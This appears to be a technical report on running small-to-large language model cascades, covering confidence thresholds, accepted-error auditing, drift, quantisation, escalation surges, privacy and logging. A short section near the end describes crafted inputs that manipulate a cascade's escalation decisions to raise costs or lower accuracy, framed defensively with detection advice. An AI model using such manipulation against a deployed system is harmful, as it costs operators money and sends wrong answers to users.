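Memory is less of a problem when the small model is much smaller than the large one. Based on the figures in *R-Stitch*, keeping a 1.5-billion-parameter model and its cache loaded for a 16,000-token answer adds 21% to the memory that a 7-billion-parameter model needs, and 5% to what a 32-billion-parameter model needs.

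### What to do with the prefix

The small model may already have made a mistake by the time the large model takes over. It can assign high probabilities to the tokens of a wrong step, and its probabilities may drop only later, when the step leads to results that don't make sense. The large model doesn't always recover from what the small model wrote. Each of the harmful tokens in R-Stitch made the large model fail a problem that it could otherwise solve.

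The methods differ in how much of the small model's work they keep:

| Method | What the large model inherits |
|---|---|
| Token-level Chow's rule, R-Stitch, R2R | Everything before the doubtful token |
| Speculative cascade | Everything before the first rejected token |
| STEER | Everything, including the doubtful step, except that it rewrites a doubtful first step |
| ReDAct | The results of earlier actions, but not the small model's reasoning for the current one |
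| Whole-answer cascade | Only the query |

STEER is the most exposed to mistakes already written, because after a low score the large model writes the next step but the doubtful one stays in place. Two of the methods that Lee and colleagues compared with STEER replace the doubtful step instead. In RSD, a trained grader scores each of the small model's steps, and the large model rewrites those that score badly. SpecReason does the same with the large model as the grader. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math, RSD was more accurate than STEER (40.5% against 39.3%) but used 24% more computation. With Gemma 3, whose output was not in the grader's training data, RSD was less accurate than STEER and still used more computation. SpecReason was less accurate than STEER with both models.

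This comparison can't show whether going back is better than continuing, because the methods also detect errors differently. The T5 experiments have a similar limit, because the whole-answer cascade and the token-level switching they compare also differ in when they decide to escalate. None of these studies stops the small model at the same point and then compares continuing, going back a step, and starting again.

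An invented example shows what such a test would need to measure. The small model has written 600 tokens of a 1,000-token answer when its score drops, and the current step began at token 500. Each token costs 1 unit to write with the small model, and 20 units to write or 4 to read with the large one.

| Choice | Small model writes | Large model reads | Large model writes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
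| Continue | 600 | 600 × 4 | 400 × 20 | 11,000 |
| Go back a step | 600 | 500 × 4 | 500 × 20 | 12,600 |
| Start again | 600 | 0 | 1,000 × 20 | 20,600 |

Continuing costs about half as much as starting again. But suppose the large model gets 85% of these queries right from scratch, 90% when it continues a correct prefix and 30% when it continues a wrong one. If a share $r$ of the prefixes are correct, continuing gives an accuracy of $0.30 + 0.60r$, which reaches 85% only when $r$ is at least 92%. A low score suggests that the prefix may be wrong, so $r$ could easily be below 92%.

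Going back a step costs only 15% more than continuing here, and it is enough if the mistake is in the current step. If the mistake came earlier, it remains in the text the large model continues from, and the DNA translation experiments suggest that a partial repair may help less than hoped.

A developer can run the missing test on a few hundred queries by saving the prefix at each handover, having the large model finish the answer in all three ways, and grading the results. Marking the first mistake in each prefix would also show how far back the system needs to go.

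## Errors, costs and manipulation in running cascades

In a test, the developer knows which answers are right, but the operator of a live cascade usually gets no signal when the small model returns a wrong answer and sees only the cost of each large-model call. Most evidence about the resulting risks comes from experiments. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) mentions commercial systems from Microsoft and Lemony.ai with savings of up to 60% and 85% respectively, but gives no rate of accepted errors for either. RouteNLP's customer-service pilot did measure this rate, which was 4.8%.

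### Accepted errors

Suppose a cascade receives 10,000 queries and the small model answers 2,000 of them incorrectly. The threshold sends 3,000 queries to the stronger model, including 1,200 of those 2,000.

| Queries | Number | Small model wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 3,000 | 1,200 | 40% |
| Accepted | 7,000 | 800 | 11.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |

The score is useful because errors are 3.5 times as common among escalated answers as among accepted ones, but 800 wrong answers still reach users.

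A team that reviews only escalated answers never sees those 800. It knows that the threshold caught 1,200 errors, but not whether that was 60% of all errors or 95%. Lowering the threshold can improve the team's figures while making the service worse. The team escalates fewer queries, and a larger share of the escalated answers are wrong, but more wrong answers reach users.

Even a good confidence signal misses some errors. *VERDI* (2026) takes its signal from the written reasoning of a model that checks other text, rather than from token probabilities. Flagging 17–23% of outputs for human review caught 71–88% of the errors, leaving 12–29% of them in the accepted set.

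To measure the accepted-error rate, the operator has to grade a random sample of accepted answers. In the example, a sample of 200 would contain about 23 wrong answers, and the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.114 \times 0.886}{200}} \approx 0.044,$$

or about 4 percentage points either way. That is enough to tell a rate of 11% from one of 3%, but not from one of 9%. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

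Using the large model to grade the sample is cheap, but it tends to underestimate the error rate because the two models often fail on the same queries. If the large model repeated 200 of the 800 errors and made no other mistakes, comparing the two models' answers would give a rate of 8.6% instead of 11.4%. People should therefore grade at least part of the sample.

Proving that the error rate is below a limit can take far more grading than estimating it. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many accepted answers an operator must grade to have an 80% chance of certifying, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 10%. If the true rate is 5%, the operator must grade 179 answers. Certifying fifty separate groups at once takes 450 answers per group at that rate, and 13,407 per group if the true rate in each is 9%. An operator who needs a certificate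 should therefore keep the cascade's error rate well below the limit.

### Confident errors on hard problems

Some of the wrong answers that a cascade accepts have confidence well above the threshold. In *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model, on the programming problems in LiveCodeBench. Their score is not a probability between 0 and 1, and it rises as the model concentrates its probability on fewer candidate tokens. Right answers had higher average confidence than wrong ones over the whole benchmark, but on problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time, wrong answers averaged 9.03 and right ones 8.79. The wrong answers also formed a long tail at the highest confidence levels.

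Raising the threshold escalates lower-scoring answers first. Many of these are right, and the operator pays for the extra calls to the stronger model while the most confident mistakes still go to users. The operator also can't simply treat hard problems differently, because Kong and colleagues identified them from graded answers, which a running cascade doesn't have for new problems.

Kong and colleagues suspect that the model commits to one approach too early. Their alternative score is the average confidence near the end of the reasoning minus a multiple of the average near the start. When they used it to choose among several programs for each problem, accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 65.7% for a single attempt. Deciding which problems to escalate is a different task, so a developer would have to test the score in a cascade.

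Hossen and colleagues found a similar weakness in much smaller models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The margin between the top two options predicted which answers the large model would correct with an average AUROC of 0.705 on topic classification and 0.612 on reading comprehension, but only 0.510 on MMLU-ProX-Lite, a set of hard knowledge and reasoning questions. The small models were often confident and wrong on these questions. Escalating the least confident half gave accuracies of 20% to 25%, while choosing the same number perfectly would have given 33% to 36%.

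*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) gives an example with more serious consequences. Laya is a 421-million-parameter classifier that answers fixed questions about records such as invoices and security alerts. The records were synthetic and another model supplied the labels, so an "error" means disagreement with that model. Of 177 accepted decisions about security incidents, 26 were errors. In one, Laya rated an incident's severity as 3 when all the labels were 4, and its calibrated confidence was exactly 1.0, so no threshold would have escalated the decision.

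The problem arose partly because isotonic regression had mapped a range of high raw scores to 1.0. An operator can keep the raw scores to tell these answers apart, and can grade extra answers from among those with the highest confidence. If a mistake on a type of query could do serious harm, it is safer to send every query of that type to a person or a stronger model, whatever its score.

### Changed inputs and prompts

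A threshold can miss its target even when the source and difficulty of the decisions stay the same. Nandakishore chose a threshold that gave 9.2% accepted errors on 1,000 decisions, against a limit of 10%. It gave 14.0% on another 1,000 from the same source. The new decisions were no harder, but Nandakishore had fitted both the calibration map and the threshold on the first set, which made their results on that set too optimistic. A map with a single temperature gave 9.4% on the first set and 10.0% on the second. Any measurement of drift should therefore use the error rate on data not used for fitting as its baseline.

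New kinds of query can do much more damage. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for two Qwen3 models that choose from a list of options, again with a limit of 10%. It then tested each model on nine changed sets of inputs with three training runs, giving 27 tests per model. A threshold on the highest option probability broke the limit in 15 tests with the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 5 with the 4-billion-parameter model. A score that also used the margin, the entropy and the number of options reduced these counts to 5 and 3.

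The worst cases were tasks with many more options than the model had seen in training. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 78.5% on familiar tasks to 19.2% on sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. On that task and one with 20 categories of financial news, even its most confident 5% of decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. A stricter threshold can't fix this, so a cascade should recognise unfamiliar tasks and send them to the stronger model without relying on the confidence score.

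Saeed and colleagues set one threshold on familiar data and another on two different tasks, then applied the stricter of the two everywhere. With this rule, the limit failed in only 3 and 2 of 27 tests, but the larger model accepted 53% of inputs instead of 60%. They found the rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

A model's average confidence can stay the same when its traffic changes, for example when a service starts to receive twice as many refund requests. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of labels in each window of 50 outputs with the usual mix. This detected 95–99% of such changes, which detectors based on confidence or on the text's embedding missed. Accuracy didn't fall in those tests, so such an alarm is a reason to grade more answers but doesn't prove that errors have risen.

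Priye and colleagues measured the harm from an outdated threshold in classifiers that sort users' requests. When 30% of requests fell outside every category, 75.3% of accepted answers were right, below the 90% target. Correcting for the new mix of requests raised this to 93.5%, but the system then accepted less than half of the requests.

Changes in what counts as a right answer, such as a change to a company's refund rules, are harder to find because the queries look the same as before. In simulations, monitoring detected a 2.5% change of this kind only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks. An operator who knows that the rules have changed should grade new examples at once instead of waiting for an alarm.

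Changes to the prompt can have effects ranging from harmless to severe. In Nandakishore's tests, removing capitals and punctuation changed 1.7% of Laya's decisions, and reordering the options changed 6.75%. Removing the message thread from customer-service records cut accuracy from 80% to 33%, while average confidence fell by only 11 percentage points. A software fault that drops part of the prompt could therefore cause the cascade to accept many wrong answers. The program should check that every required field is present before it calls the model.

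### New model versions and number formats

Two versions of a model can be almost equally accurate and still need different thresholds, so an accuracy test alone may not show that the threshold should change. Nandakishore trained a second version of Laya with the same recipe. Its accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 76.7% for the original, but its ECE was 0.151 instead of 0.214, and the same procedure for choosing a threshold gave 0.75 instead of 0.70.

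A new model version can also stop returning log-probabilities, which leaves the cascade without a score. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), seven of the nine models tested returned none. One possible replacement is the probability that a small open-weight model gives to the proposed answer after reading the same context. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) tested this on agents that call software functions or write code. The small model's log-probabilities ranked actions by reliability better than the agent's stated confidence or the agreement among its samples. A cascade that switches to this method needs a new threshold.

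Operators often save memory by *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. This can change the model's scores while changing few of its answers. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) studied a model that answers questions about images. With 4-bit weights, 265 of 9,000 answers changed, and accuracy was within 0.1 points of the 8-bit version's. By the paper's main measure, the answer scores moved about eight times as far with 4 bits as with 8.

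Adding a constant to every score won't necessarily undo the effect of quantisation. *ReSET* (2026) found that quantisation raised entropy at tokens where the model had been nearly certain and lowered it at very uncertain tokens in difficult reasoning steps. Scores can therefore move in both directions and change order. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which 4-bit weights had the most effect on examples the original model was already unsure about. Many of these are likely to lie near an escalation threshold.

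Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured the effect of keeping an old threshold after changing a model's number format or temperature. They tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro with a conformal method that rules out unlikely options and should keep the right one 90% of the time. When the threshold was both set and used with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5, the method kept the right option 90.2% of the time. When the threshold came from eleven other combinations of number format and temperature, the average was 63.9%, and with the worst combination for each model it was 50.8%.

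Number format probably accounts for only part of that drop, because nine of the eleven combinations also differed in temperature. The effect was much smaller on some other tasks. Still, the threshold is specific to the configuration it was fitted on, including the model version, prompt, number format and sampling settings. Before changing any of these, the operator can run a saved set of graded queries through the old and new configurations and compare the escalation and accepted-error rates at the current threshold. If either rate has changed, the threshold needs refitting.

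### Surges in escalation

When scores are too low, a cascade wastes money by escalating decisions that the weaker model got right. Laya's original scores averaged 0.55, although 77% of its decisions were right. At a threshold of 0.70, a cascade using those scores would have escalated 81% of decisions. After calibration, the same threshold escalated 33%.

Harder queries or a new mix of users can also cause a surge in escalations. Hossen and colleagues used one ranking for English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu queries and found that escalation rates differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. Suppose a threshold escalates 30% of queries in one language and 60% in another. If the second language grows from 10% of traffic to 50%, the overall rate rises from 33% to 45%, even with the same model and threshold. In Hossen and colleagues' experiments, giving each language the same escalation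 rate removed the gap with little loss of overall accuracy.

At the earlier example prices of 1 unit for the small model and 20 for the large one, doubling the escalation rate from 30% to 60% raises the average cost per query from 7 units to 13. The large model also receives twice as many calls. If its servers can't handle them, a queue forms, and users whose queries are escalated wait in it on top of the time the small model has already taken.

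*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) describes C3PO, a method that limits the probability that a query costs more than a chosen amount. In a two-model cascade, only escalated queries cost more than the small model alone, so this amounts to limiting the escalation rate. Like other conformal guarantees, this limit may fail during a surge, when the traffic has changed, so the operator also needs a hard limit on large-model calls.

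The system then needs a rule for queries beyond the large model's limit. Suppose 6,000 queries score below the threshold but the large model can take only 4,000. If the cascade returns the small model's answers to the other 2,000 and 40% of them are wrong, users get 800 wrong answers. The cascade can keep the problem visible by making those users wait, declining to answer or marking the answers as uncertain. If it must return some of the small model's answers unmarked, it should choose those with the highest scores.

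ChatGPT has had documented problems with both too little and too much use of a stronger model, though it used a router instead of a token-probability cascade. Fortune (2025) reported that the GPT-5 release in August 2025 included a router that switched to deeper reasoning when a question needed it. Within days of the release, the switch failed for part of a day. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. An operator can catch such a fault early with an alarm for sudden drops in the escalation rate. Without one, the operator may mistake the lower cost for an improvement.

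OpenAI's ChatGPT router raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% over four months, according to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a short secondary summary. OpenAI ended automatic switching on its free and Go plans in December 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the decision to cost, while the summary says that daily use had fallen because people preferred faster answers. An operator should therefore measure the delay that escalation adds as well as its price.

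### Private data leaving a device

Some cascades run the small model on a phone or a company's own computer and the large model in the cloud. Each escalation sends the user's query to another machine, often one owned by another company. Saving money and protecting privacy can require very different escalation rates. In Nguyen's simulation on MMLU-Pro, escalating 80% of questions saved 18% of the cloud model's cost, but all of those questions would have left the device.

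A confidence score doesn't measure whether a query is private, so an unusual medical question could easily get a low score and be sent from the device to the cloud. Scores can also differ between languages, so speakers of one language might have far more of their queries sent away. Switching to the large model partway through a task can reveal more than the query, since that model may also receive the documents and earlier messages in the prefix.

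Before using the confidence score, the system should check whether the query is allowed to leave the device. If it isn't, the system can return the local answer with a warning, decline to answer, or ask the user for permission to send it. The graded samples and logs need the same protection because they also contain users' text.

### Manipulation

*When Efficiency Backfires* reports experiments in which deliberately crafted inputs changed cascades' escalation decisions and raised their costs or lowered their accuracy. Those cascades used a separate small model to decide when to escalate, so the effect may be larger or smaller in cascades that use a threshold on token probabilities.

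An attack meant to raise costs may show up as an unusually high escalation rate from a few accounts. Capping large-model calls per account limits the damage. An attack meant to lower accuracy is harder to notice because it adds wrong answers that the cascade accepts instead of escalating, so the audit should include extra answers from accounts with unusually low escalation rates.

### What to log

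Three measures cover most of these risks:

| Measure | How to get it | What a change can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | Count calls to the large model | New inputs, settings or model versions have moved the scores |
| Accepted-error rate | Grade a random sample of accepted answers | The threshold is too low, or the score has become less informative |
| Large model's accuracy on escalated queries | Grade a random sample of them | The large model is failing on more of the queries it receives |

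The escalation rate gives the earliest warning of a change because it can be measured without grading answers. At a rate of 30%, a sample of 1,000 queries is enough to estimate it to within about 3 percentage points. If the operator fixes the rate instead of the threshold, a change can be detected by tracking the threshold needed to maintain that rate.

The benefit of escalation can be measured only by comparing the large model's accuracy with the small model's on the same queries. In the example at the start, the small model was right on 1,800 of the 3,000 escalated queries. If the large model is right on 2,250 of them, escalation adds 450 right answers, or one for every 6.7 calls. The small model's answers already exist, so the comparison requires only the extra work of grading them.

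As with thresholds, the operator should split all three measures by the length of the small model's output. Suppose 5,000 of the 7,000 accepted answers are short and 6% of those are wrong, while the other 2,000 are long and 25% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is still 11.4%. If the operator audits 200 answers at random, only about 57 will be long, which is enough to estimate the error rate for long answers to within 11 points. Grading 100 short and 100 long answers instead narrows that margin to about 8.5 points. The operator can still estimate the overall rate to within about 4 points by weighting the two groups by their share of traffic.

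Sending a random 1% of all queries to both models supplies data for every measure. At 10,000 queries a day, this produces 100 pairs of answers and requires about 70 extra large-model calls. After three days, the sample contains about 210 accepted answers, which is enough for the basic audit. The same graded pairs can later help fit a new threshold.

Each log entry should also record the configuration and the unrounded score, because rounding can make high scores indistinguishable. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, 65% to 94% of scores from the two models that returned log-probabilities were above 0.99. With GPT-4o-mini's scores rounded to four decimal places, a system limited to 5% errors could accept at most 5% of answers. Spreading the scores out by temperature scaling before rounding raised that share to between 63% and 75%. With exact scores and thresholds,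 the scaling made no difference.
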